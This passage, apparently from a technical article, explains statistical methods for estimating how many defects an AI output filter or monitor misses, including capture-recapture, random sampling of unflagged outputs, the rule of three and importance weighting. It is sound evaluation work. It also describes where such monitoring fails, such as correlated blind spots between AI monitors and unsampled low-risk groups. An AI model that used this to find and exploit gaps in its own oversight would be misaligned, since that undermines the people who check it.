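The method assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that B is as likely to catch a defect that A caught as one that A missed. B's success rate on the defects A caught then estimates its success rate on all defects.

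The tester study provides a rare chance to check this, because the true total is known. The calculation here is arithmetic on Anthropic's published counts, not a result that the company reported. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, the classifier caught 937, and 137 were caught by both, so

total = (143 × 937) / 137 = 978

missed by both = (6 × 800) / 137 = 35

The true figures are 1,053 commands in total and 110 that both the testers and the classifier missed. The estimated total is only 7% too low, but most of it is the 943 commands that the testers or the classifier had already caught. The method was supposed to estimate how many they had missed, and its estimate was less than a third of the true number.

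The testers and the classifier weren't independent detectors. The classifier missed 11% of commands overall, so if they had been independent, it would have missed about 16 of the 143 commands that testers refused, but it missed only six. Commands that people recognised as dangerous were also easier for the classifier to catch.

Based on the estimated total, the classifier's miss rate would be 41 out of 978, or 4%, the same as its miss rate on the commands that testers refused. The rates match because measuring a filter on reported cases is a form of capture–recapture in which the people who report cases are the other detector. It therefore depends on the same assumption of independence.

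An even simpler method is to pool every case that any detector caught and treat the pool as complete. In the tester study, the pool held 943 commands and the classifier missed six of them, a miss rate of 0.6%.

| Commands in the denominator | Classifier's misses | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught by the tester or the classifier | 6 of 943 | 0.6% |
| Refused by the tester | 6 of 143 | 4% |
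| All planted commands | 116 of 1,053 | 11% |

Researchers who screen scientific papers often have to measure misses against a pool of papers that at least one screening kept. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of screening decisions, some by people and some by language models, on 316 papers that belonged in a review. All nine sets kept 84 of these papers, and seven papers were kept in only one set, which in each case was produced by people. None of the 316 could have been missed by all nine, because the researchers only confirmed papers that at least one of the original screenings had kept. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from these figures how many suitable papers all the screenings missed.

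### Why shared blind spots lower the estimate

A large overlap between two detectors lowers the capture–recapture estimate of how many defects remain, even if the overlap is large because the same defects are easy for both to catch. Suppose a system has 500 obvious defects and 500 subtle ones. Each detector catches 90% of the obvious defects and 10% of the subtle ones, and the two detectors' catches are independent within each kind.

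Each detector then catches 500 defects. Both catch 410 of the same defects, nearly all obvious, so the estimated total is 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610. The method therefore estimates that both detectors missed about 20 defects, when the actual number is 410. If the system also contained 10,000 defects that neither detector could recognise, the estimate would still be 610.

This kind of dependence is common. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2015) describes the same problem in lists of killings, which may draw on the same sources or on similar communities. It uses three or more lists to estimate how strongly they depend on one another. A third list helps,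 but the analyst still has to make an assumption about cases no list could reach.

Two AI monitors may be a particularly poor pair for estimating how many cases go unflagged. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that pairs its best monitor with its second-best could therefore see a large overlap in what they flag and wrongly conclude that they miss little.

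In Dong's work, auditors from three model families read 110 defective programs, and 57 of the programs were not flagged in any of the 20 readings. Two AI raters later judged that, for 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do, so the auditors had little chance of recognising the defect from what they could see. Adding three more families and 20 more readings reduced the number of unflagged programs to 32.

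Capture–recapture estimates are more accurate when the detectors work in different ways. Dong also planted faults in 140 data items and checked them with a fixed set of rules and an AI auditor. The rules flagged 92 of the faulty items and the auditor flagged 65. At least one of them flagged 112, so both flagged 45. From these counts, capture–recapture estimates that there were 133 faulty items and that both detectors missed 21. The true figures were 140 and 28, so the estimates are still too low, but they are much closer than in the tester study.

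The estimate can also be too high. If one detector is better at finding the defects that the other misses, the overlap is smaller than chance would produce, as *Use of the capture-recapture technique* points out about searches for medical papers. An analyst who has good reason to think that the detectors tend to miss the same defects can treat the estimate as a minimum. In the tester study, it would have been correct to say that both detectors missed at least 35 commands, and that the classifier missed at least 4%.

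Using more detectors reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on software documents that had a known number of defects and had been inspected by professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The totals for the NASA documents came from defects that surfaced later in development, so they may be incomplete and the true errors could be larger.

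A rough estimate of the number of missed cases may still be good enough for some decisions. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-inspector teams deciding whether to inspect a piece of software again. A version of capture–recapture that corrects for small samples led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. A rough estimate is harder to defend as the basis for a published miss rate, which depends directly on the number of missed cases.

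It is safe to assume the two detectors are independent if one of them is a careful check of randomly drawn cases, because the chance of drawing a case doesn't depend on how obvious its defect is or whether the filter caught it. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, used this design to estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had had a recurrence. They combined routine hospital reports, which didn't need to be representative, with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' medical records.

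## Drawing a random sample of the unflagged cases

In the running example, the company can estimate how many of the 980,000 unflagged outputs are defective by having people read a random sample of them. This requires no assumptions about how the filter works or whether the defects it misses resemble the ones it catches.

A sample of the unflagged cases can show that a search missed far more than the people running it believed. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes a study by Blair and Maron of lawyers defending a real case. The lawyers searched their client's documents until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant ones. They then read a sample of the documents their searches hadn't retrieved. Judging by that sample, they had found only about 20%.

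### The procedure

1. Fix the population and the period before anyone reads anything. Here the population is every output that the filter scanned and passed in one month. The log must be complete, because nobody can draw an output that isn't in it.
2. Let a random number generator pick the cases. If it picks 3,000 of the 980,000, each has the same known chance of selection (its inclusion probability), about one in 327. The chances can also differ between outputs, as long as the company records them.
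3. Have people judge the sample by the standard they use for flagged outputs. If they count a wrong date as a defect in the queue but let it go in the sample, recall will look too high. It helps to mix the sample into the ordinary queue unmarked, since reviewers may read less carefully when they know that the filter passed an output.
4. Divide the number of defects found by the sample size. This gives the unflagged defect rate.
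5. Multiply that rate by 980,000 to estimate the misses, then calculate recall. Do the same with the lowest and highest plausible rates to get a range.

### When the sample contains no defects

Suppose the reviewers read 300 unflagged outputs and find no defects. The estimated defect rate is then zero and the estimated recall is 100%, but neither estimate is credible. The company can instead calculate how high the defect rate could be before a sample with no defects would be very unlikely.

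If a share p of the unflagged outputs is defective, a randomly drawn output is sound with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate is above 3/n, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no problem cases is less than 5%.

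Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had reported operations without a single complication, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance also recommends using 3/n when a side effect never appeared in trials, and advises against calculating its frequency from later reports. The same paper warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is if people read the upper limit as an estimate.

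For the running example, the rule gives these figures.

| Sample size, no defects found | Upper limit on unflagged defect rate | Most misses | Lowest recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 9,800 | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 980 | 84% |
| 5,300 | 0.057% | 555 | 90% |
| 11,200 | 0.027% | 263 | 95% |

A clean sample of 300 sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with a filter that misses two defects in three.

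The result in the last row is also hard to achieve. If a filter's recall is exactly 95%, a sample of 11,200 will contain about three defects on average, and will contain none only 5% of the time. Even at 98.8% recall, the chance of finding no defects is only about half. A company that wants to demonstrate 95% recall this way needs either a filter with recall well above 95% or a larger sample, which could contain a few defects and still support the claim.

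Sample sizes are easy to misread when described by their margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes sellers of legal search software for quoting "±5% at a 95% confidence level" when they mean only a random sample of 385 documents. The ±5% applies to the share of sampled documents that are relevant, not to recall, and only in the worst case, where that share is about half. In the running example, a clean sample of 385 would put recall between 40% and 100%.

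Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own filter and report only a single best estimate have an incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss. If the filter misses 980 defects, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, which would let the evaluators report a recall of 100%. With a sample of 3,000, the chance is 5%. Reporting the range removes the incentive, because a smaller sample gives a worse lower limit.

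### When the sample contains a few defects

If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged outputs and find three defects, the estimated defect rate among unflagged outputs is 0.1%, which implies about 980 missed defects and a recall of 84%.

Three is a small number, and another draw could easily have contained one defect or six. The standard "exact" range for the true rate, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. At the lower limit, the chance of finding three or more defects is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the chance of finding three or fewer is 2.5%. This range implies that the company has missed roughly 200 to 2,860 defects and that its recall is between 64% and 96%.

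That range is wide but still useful, because before the sample, recall could have been almost anything. Reading more outputs narrows the range slowly. If the company read 12,000 unflagged outputs and found 12 defects, its best estimate of recall would still be 84%, with a range of about 74% to 91%.

The usual plus-or-minus formula doesn't work with so few defects. Here it would give a range of −130 to 2,090 misses. Webber found the same problem in the results of a legal search competition, where the formula gave one team an upper limit on recall of 107%.

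So far, all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs, because reviewers read every flagged one. If they read only a sample of the flagged outputs, the 5,000 becomes an estimate too. Webber simulates many plausible pairs of defect counts, one for flagged outputs and one for unflagged, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the middle 95% of the results. In simulations modelled on large legal searches, these ranges contained the true recall the intended 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the plus-or-minus method.

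The same sample can also be adequate for one filter and inadequate for another. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, an article from an association of legal document specialists, compares two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a random sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, so between about 400 and 3,000 relevant documents remain. Recall is at least 91% if reviewers have already found 30,000 relevant documents, but it could be as low as 57% if they have found only 4,000.

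It therefore makes sense to choose the recall one wants to show and calculate the sample size from that. ACEDS does this for the second review, with a target of 75%. Having found 4,000 relevant documents, reviewers have reached 75% recall if 1,333 remain, which is 1.33% of the 100,000. The analyst expects a rate of about 0.65% and calculates that a sample of 1,078 with no more than seven relevant documents would keep the upper limit below 1.33%. In the example, reviewers find three, which puts recall between 83% and 99%.

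### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic under another name. Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias sorts patients by test result, finds the disease rate among those in each group who had the definitive test, and applies that rate to the others in the group:

estimated cases in a group = group size × (cases found / patients verified)

In the running example, the flagged group has 20,000 × (5,000 / 20,000) = 5,000 defects, and the unflagged group has 980,000 × (3 / 3,000) = 980, so recall is 84%, as before. The same calculation lowered the sensitivity of the hypothetical cancer scan from 91% to 57%. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing* describes a real cervical screening programme in India, where correcting for verification bias lowered sensitivity and raised specificity for every test.

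The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the verified ones are typical of the rest. Randomly choosing which patients to verify makes this true by design; otherwise, the analyst has to justify the assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the result may depend on very few patients. Five cancers were found among people with normal scans, and Cronin and Vickers recalculated the scan's sensitivity as if there had been fewer. It would have been 77% with two such cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also examined a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancer. No woman who tested negative in that study was found to have the disease. If one had been, the corrected sensitivity would have been 70%.

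*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applied the correction to a prostate screening study in which 403 men each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA blood test. Men with at least one positive result were advised to have a biopsy. Of these 182 men, 165 had the biopsy and 17 withdrew. The other 221 men tested negative on all three, and only one of them had a biopsy.

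Three yes-or-no tests give eight possible combinations of results, so the researchers divided the men into eight groups and used each group's biopsy results to estimate the results for its unverified members. The estimated number of significant cancers rose from 16 to 18. The specificity of MRI rose from 51% to 79%, because the calculation now included the men who had tested negative on all three tests. Its sensitivity rose only slightly, from 87.5% to 87.9%.

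The new specificity is believable, since a few undetected cancers among the 221 men would barely change it. The new sensitivity is much less reliable, because the correction gave 220 unverified men the cancer rate of a single man, whose biopsy evidently found no significant cancer. If it had found one, the formula would have counted all 221 as having cancer, and the sensitivity of MRI would have come out at about 7%. He wasn't chosen at random either, since he had his biopsy after a computer program flagged his MRI scan. Day and colleagues note that the method needs some verified men in the all-negative group, and they consider this one enough. One man is enough for the formula to produce a number, but his result is almost no evidence about missed cancers. Day and colleagues also pass on the better advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

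*The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional* (Bigras and de Marval, 2005) reports a Swiss study that randomly sampled unflagged cases. The researchers gave 13,842 women both an HPV test and a Pap test, in which a laboratory looks for abnormal cells. Both tests were negative for 12,508 women, and the researchers biopsied 502 of these, chosen at random. None had a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer. The paper gives the sensitivity of the HPV test as 97%, with a range of 92% to 99%.

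However, finding no lesions in 502 biopsies is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% by the rule of three, or about 75 lesions among the 12,508 women. The published rates imply about 104 lesions among the women with a positive test, and the HPV test detected about 101 of them. If both tests missed another 75, the HPV test's sensitivity would be 56%. The true figure is probably much higher, but 502 biopsies are too few to show that.

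The researchers also state that at least 99.98% of women who test negative on both tests are free of such lesions. Supporting that limit would take more than 12,000 biopsies without a lesion. Later in the paper, they pool their biopsies with those from two other studies, for a total of 1,926 without a lesion, and give a limit of 99.84%, which agrees with the rule of three. If the three groups of women are comparable, at most about 20 lesions went undetected in the Swiss study, and the HPV test's sensitivity was at least 82%.

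### Samples that only look random

The Swiss researchers had to invite up to 700 women to obtain 502 biopsies. If the women who declined had a different rate of disease from those who accepted, the estimate is slightly biased, and no calculation based on the 502 biopsies can detect this. Some AI outputs may similarly be missing from a log because a customer opted out of storage or a system failed to save them. The company should count the missing outputs and report the number next to the result.

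A convenience sample of the unflagged cases is worse than a random one. *Protecting the underscreened women in developed countries*, a cervical screening study in Catalonia, had biopsy results for about 7% of the women who tested negative, but the researchers didn't know why those women had been biopsied. None of them had the disease, and the researchers concluded that any bias must be small. But nobody can put a limit on the miss rate without knowing the reason for the biopsies. Finding no disease would be stronger evidence of a low miss rate than the same result in a random sample if doctors had ordered the biopsies because something worried them, and weaker evidence if the biopsies were by-products of unrelated operations on healthy women.

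A company can easily draw a sample by taking the latest 3,000 unflagged outputs, the first 3,000 in a database, or the ones from a customer who is happy to share data. Any of these samples could be representative, but the rule of three assumes that every unflagged output had the same chance of selection. A company that can't state that chance has no basis for using the rule.

### Defects that come in clusters

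One fault can cause thousands of defects. InfoQ's *anthropic infrastructure bugs* (2025) reports that three overlapping bugs degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude in August and early September 2025. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's account, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests were likely to go there too.

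Clusters like these are not a problem if the company draws single outputs at random from the whole month. Each output still has the same chance of selection, and the calculated range is still valid for that month. Drawing outputs in groups is a problem if the outputs in a session tend to be good or bad together, because the later ones add little information. A company might still be tempted to do it, because reading 30 outputs from one session is quicker than reading one from each of 30 sessions.

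Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of outputs read per session, and ρ measures how alike outputs from the same session are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different sessions, and 1 if every session is either entirely sound or entirely defective. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independently drawn outputs that would be equally informative.

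Suppose the company reads 100 sessions of 30 outputs each and finds no defects. If the outputs were independent, the lower limit on recall would be 84%. If ρ, the correlation in defects between outputs from the same session, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 3,000 outputs then give about as much information as 770 independent ones, and the limit falls to about 57%. If ρ is 1, they give only as much information as 100 independent outputs, one for each session, and the limit is about 15%.

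A clean sample can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no defects to cluster. The company would have to estimate ρ from the flagged outputs or from earlier months, or it could assume the worst case and count sessions instead of outputs.

Researchers who test language models often run the same question several times, and the repeated answers tend to be right or wrong together. Standard errors can more than triple once the calculation allows for this, according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), as cited in *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing such tests. Tripling the standard error corresponds to a design effect of nine, so 3,000 answers would give about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

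### A filter or model that changes during the month

Anthropic's routing bug also grew, from about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it began on August 5 to 16% at its peak on August 31, two days after the company changed how it spread traffic across its servers. Not every misrouted request produced a bad answer, but a sample drawn in the first half of August would not have shown how common misrouting was by the end of the month.

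In the running example, suppose 0.1% of unflagged outputs are defective for the first 27 days of a 30-day month, and then an update to the AI system raises the rate to 2%. The average for the whole month is 0.29%, or about 2,840 misses. If the queue still contains 5,000 defects, recall is 64%. A company that drew its whole sample before the update would expect to find a rate of 0.1% and report a recall of 84%.

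Drawing from all 30 days solves this. A sample of 3,000 would include about 300 outputs from the last three days, with about six defects among them, compared with about three among the other 2,700. Anyone who looked at the dates would notice the difference. Recording which version of the AI system produced each output would help explain it.

A change to the filter raises the same problem, and also changes which outputs count as unflagged. If the company raises the threshold halfway through the month, it is safest to treat the two halves as separate populations, each with its own sample and recall estimate. Likewise, a sample from March measures recall only for March. Using it for April assumes that the filter, the AI system and the work people give it have stayed much the same.

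### Sampling the whole population instead

The company could also draw its sample from all 1,000,000 outputs, flagged and unflagged. In a random 3,000, about 60 would be flagged, and about 15 of those would be defective. If the filter misses 980 defects, the sample would also contain about three unflagged defects. Estimated recall would be 15 out of 18, or 83%, with a range of 59% to 96%.

This is slightly worse than the 64% to 96% from sampling only the unflagged outputs, because it estimates the number of flagged defects from 15 of them. Reviewers have read the whole queue, so the company knows that number is exactly 5,000. The difference is small here because most of the uncertainty comes from the three misses.

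Sampling the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately can give a more precise estimate than drawing one sample from the whole collection. Oard and Webber give an example in which a search retrieves 5,000 of 500,000 documents. The collection has 5,000 relevant documents, half of them among those retrieved. With a random sample of 2,400 documents from the whole collection, 95% of the estimates of the number of relevant documents would fall between about 3,170 and 7,190. Drawing a tenth of the sample from the retrieved documents and the rest from the others narrows this range to between 3,580 and 6,620. A sample divided this way would need only about 1,360 documents to match the precision of the undivided sample. Webber found that drawing 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the unretrieved ones comes close to the narrowest range for recall in most of the conditions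 he tried, but makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

ACEDS gives a larger difference for its second review, where the sample of the unread part had 1,078 documents and a sample of the whole collection would need around 5,000. The larger sample would be somewhat more precise, estimating recall to within five percentage points, while the smaller one gave a range of 83% to 99%. Most of the difference in size would remain at equal precision, because only 3% of the collection is relevant and an estimate based on the sample alone can use only the relevant documents in it.

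If reviewers have already read every flagged case, as in exception-based review, sampling only the unflagged cases takes less work than sampling the whole population. A whole-population sample is more useful when nobody has reviewed the flagged cases yet, or when the company hasn't chosen a filter. The company can have people judge one random sample of outputs, then use it to compare any number of filters and thresholds. It can also estimate prevalence directly from the sample. Reviewers judge flagged and unflagged outputs together, which makes it easier to hold both to the same standard.

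When a filter flags very few outputs, including flagged cases in the sample adds little reading. In the running example, a random sample of about 3,060 outputs from the whole population would contain about 3,000 unflagged ones. The company could use those 3,000 with the known count of 5,000 to calculate recall, and use the other 60 to check whether reviewers repeat their earlier verdicts. If the filter flagged half of all outputs, the company would have to read about 6,000 to get 3,000 unflagged ones.

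## Estimating misses when defects are rare

A random sample of a few thousand unflagged outputs works reasonably well when about one in a thousand is defective. Some harms matter at much lower rates, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's live database. By the rule of three, showing that a harm occurs at most once in ten million cases requires about 30 million randomly drawn cases with no instance of the harm. Reading them at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. The company in the running example produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, so it would have to review every output it produces for two and a half years.

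### What a clean record leaves open

AI developers meet the same limit when they test a model before release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a model in use may process billions of queries a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on school mathematics problems, and where a model made no errors in a million runs, the error rate could still be as high as 5.3 per million. (The rule of three gives 3 per million. The higher figure matches a 99% interval instead of a 95% one.)

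In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a more realistic test at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They acknowledge that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a million simulated ones. The chance that it appears is about 10%.

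Noticing a new kind of failure takes more than one example, which raises the limit further. In a sample of about 700,000 real replies, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. The rule of three would give one in 233,000. Their limit is higher because they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

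Estimating a defect rate takes more cases than showing that it is below some limit. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) explains how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, and says that an estimate within 20% of the true rate requires finding roughly 100 violations. Finding 100 defects means reading about 100,000 unflagged outputs if 0.1% of them are defective, and about a billion for a harm that occurs in one in ten million.

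### Corrections that rest on a handful of misses

Nobody can read that much, so one alternative is to take whatever unflagged cases people happen to have checked and correct the result with a formula. In 2008, Cronin and Vickers tested how well this works when the checked cases include few misses, using simulated data designed to resemble a typical screening study.

Each simulated study had 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the disease, and a test that tended to give sick people higher scores. The test's true AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.750, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then hid the disease status of most people, as happens when only some have a biopsy. In the main version they kept the status of 10% of people, ranging from 0.6% of those in the lowest tenth of scores to 34%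 of those in the highest. They applied the Begg–Greenes correction and compared the result with the true value. They repeated this 2,000 times for each pattern of checking.

| Share of people checked | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | 95% intervals that contained the true AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone (no correction needed) | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60%, mostly high scorers | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
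| 30%, mostly high scorers | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 10%, mostly high scorers | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread fairly evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost none from the lowest four-tenths | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

When only 10% of people were checked, mostly high scorers, the same test could look nearly useless in one study and very good in the next. Cronin and Vickers estimate that such a study of 5,000 people is about as precise as a study of 100 in which everyone is checked. The correction's main assumption held throughout, because the chance of being checked depended only on the test score. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758, close to the true value, but individual studies gave unreliable estimates because each contained so few verified misses.

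In the last two rows, checking 500 people across the whole range of scores gave better results than checking 3,000 people who almost all had high scores. Extra checks of high scorers help little when the uncertainty is about low scorers.

The intervals were also too narrow. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data to see how much the result varies. If the observed data contain no misses, none of the new samples will either, so the calculated uncertainty about misses is zero.

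A published study of the PSA test for prostate cancer reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60, having apparently found no cancers among those with PSA below 0.9. Cronin and Vickers calculate that finding a single cancer in that group would have lowered the AUC to 0.78. The group had an estimated 2,300 men, and well over 100 of them had cancer, judging by a trial that biopsied men regardless of PSA level.

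The correction works much better with more verified misses. In a heart study with 32 of them, corrected sensitivity was 65%, and a count of 25 or 40 would have changed it by only about three percentage points.

### Unequal chances of selection

The company can find more misses without reading more cases by sampling more heavily from the cases where misses are more likely. This deliberately makes the sample unrepresentative, but the company can correct for that exactly if it knows each case's probability of being included.

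Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, supplied the standard estimator. Each defect in the sample counts as one divided by its inclusion probability:

estimated defects = sum of 1/π over the defects found

Here π is the case's inclusion probability, so a defect that had a one-in-50 chance of selection counts as 50, as in Stripe's random releases of payments. A defective case adds 1/π to the total with probability π and nothing otherwise, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 on average. The total therefore equals the true number of defects on average. This holds even if the chances differ between cases, as long as none is zero.

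Suppose the company splits its 980,000 unflagged outputs into two groups by filter score, the 98,000 with the highest scores and the other 882,000. Reviewers read a random 2,000 from each group.

| Group | Outputs | Read | Each defect counts as | Defects found | Estimated misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher scores | 98,000 | 2,000 | 49 | 16 | 784 |
| Lower scores | 882,000 | 2,000 | 441 | 0 | 0 |
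| All unflagged | 980,000 | 4,000 | | 16 | 784 |

The estimate is 784 misses, so estimated recall is 5,000 out of 5,784, or 86%. Pooling the two samples would give 16 defects in 4,000, or 0.4%, and an estimate of 3,920 misses, which is five times too high.

The sample from the lower group contained no defects, but by the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the outputs in that group could still be defective, or about 1,320. The 16 defects found in the higher group are consistent with anywhere from about 450 to 1,270 misses. If both groups are at their upper limits, which is unlikely, the filter missed about 2,590 defects and its recall is 66%.

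The large group in which reviewers found no defects contributes more to the uncertainty than the small group in which they found all of them. A plain random sample of 4,000 would have included about 3,600 lower-scoring outputs. If all of those were clean, the upper bound on misses in that group would have been about 735. Sampling more heavily from the higher-scoring outputs improves the estimate for that group but makes the estimate for the lower-scoring group less precise.

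Skewing the sample is still worthwhile if the scores are informative. Suppose the higher group contains 784 misses and the lower group 88. The skewed sample's estimate of the total would typically be off by about 280, compared with 460 for a plain sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 11,000 outputs to be as accurate.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off. With 88 misses in the lower group, a sample of 2,000 contains none of them about 82% of the time, and the estimate for that group is 88 too low. The rest of the time it usually contains one, which counts as 441, so the estimate is about 350 too high. One reviewer's mistake in the lower group would also count as 441, so a second person should probably check any defect found there.

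Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. The company then weights the results to correct for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with risk scores as with selection by views alone.

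The estimate stays unbiased even if the risk scores are inaccurate, because the weights still match the actual sampling probabilities. With less accurate scores, the sample contains fewer violations and the estimate is less precise. When Pinterest updates the model behind the scores, it makes the estimate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two agree within their margins of error. It has found that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is one more reason not to measure misses from reports.

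Very uneven weights make estimates unstable, as Stripe found, so Pinterest tracks an "effective sample size", the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, has the same difficulty with rare driving events. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate the rates of these events with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. They developed their statistical model largely because it is hard to get reliable confidence intervals for those rates.

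Researchers who test language models can generate new outputs as well as choose among existing ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes drawing outputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then weighting each output by how likely it would have been in normal use. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for their simulated deployments. These methods could measure a failure rate of one in ten million without 30 million trials, but only for the kinds of failure that the altered sampling makes more common. Failures that it makes rarer, or that depend on a situation nobody simulated, remain as hard to measure as before.

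### A group with no chance of selection

Weighting can't correct for leaving a group out of the sample. Suppose the company reads 4,000 outputs from the higher-scoring group and none from the lower-scoring one. It finds 32 defects, each of which counts as 24.5, so the estimate is again 784. That is a good estimate of the misses among the 98,000 higher-scoring outputs. But the sample and its weights would be the same whether the other 882,000 outputs contained no defects or 8,820 (1%).

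The formula fails here because it would have to divide by zero for the missing group. The software gives no warning, because the sample contains no outputs from that group and the division never takes place. It adds up the weights of the defects in the sample, so its total counts every output in the missing group as free of defects. Raising the other weights until they add up to 980,000 would replace that assumption with another, that lower-scoring outputs are defective as often as higher-scoring ones.

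Cronin and Vickers draw the same conclusion about PSA and advise against corrected estimates for levels below which no man has a biopsy. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) makes the same point about content moderation, where platforms often review no low-risk items.

The remedy is to give every case some chance of being sampled, however small. Pinterest's formula adds a small constant to each item's risk score, so items with scores near zero can still be drawn. New items without a score get a stand-in, such as the day's median. Otherwise, a new kind of violation might be left out of the sample until the safety models could score it. A very small chance is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but the estimate will be too imprecise to be useful. If only five of the 882,000 lower-scoring outputs enter the sample, each represents 176,400 outputs, so a single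 miss among them adds 176,400 to the estimate.

### Model graders with human checks

A language model can read far more outputs than people can, so the company could use one to grade all 980,000 unflagged outputs and count the defects it reports. But the grader makes mistakes, and grading more outputs doesn't lower its error rate. It may also miss the same kinds of defects that the filter misses.

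Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses a small set of human verdicts to measure the grader's error and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) contrasts this with the usual effort to build a better grader: the method accepts that the grader is biased and corrects for it. The company grades everything by model, has people judge a random subsample, and calculates

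estimated defect rate = model's rate on all outputs + average of (human verdict − model verdict) in the subsample

A verdict is 1 for defective and 0 for sound, so a defect the model missed adds 1 to the sum of differences, a false alarm subtracts 1, and agreement adds nothing.

Suppose the unflagged outputs contain 980 defects, and people read a random 10,000 of these outputs. The table compares a good grader, which catches 80% of the defects, with one that shares most of the filter's blind spots and catches 10%. Each grader also marks 98 sound outputs as defective. The sample people read is a typical one.

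| | Good grader | Grader that shares the blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs the model marks defective | 882 | 196 |
| Defects in the human sample that the model missed | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms in the human sample | 1 | 1 |
| Correction, scaled up to 980,000 | +98 | +784 |
| Corrected estimate | 980 | 980 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 170 | 310 |

The corrected estimate is right on average for both graders because the model's verdicts cancel out. The formula adds the model's average verdict over all outputs and subtracts its average verdict over a random subsample. These are equal on average, which leaves the average human verdict. The same is true of any grader, including one that calls everything sound. But the method treats the human verdicts as the truth, so the estimate depends on their being right.

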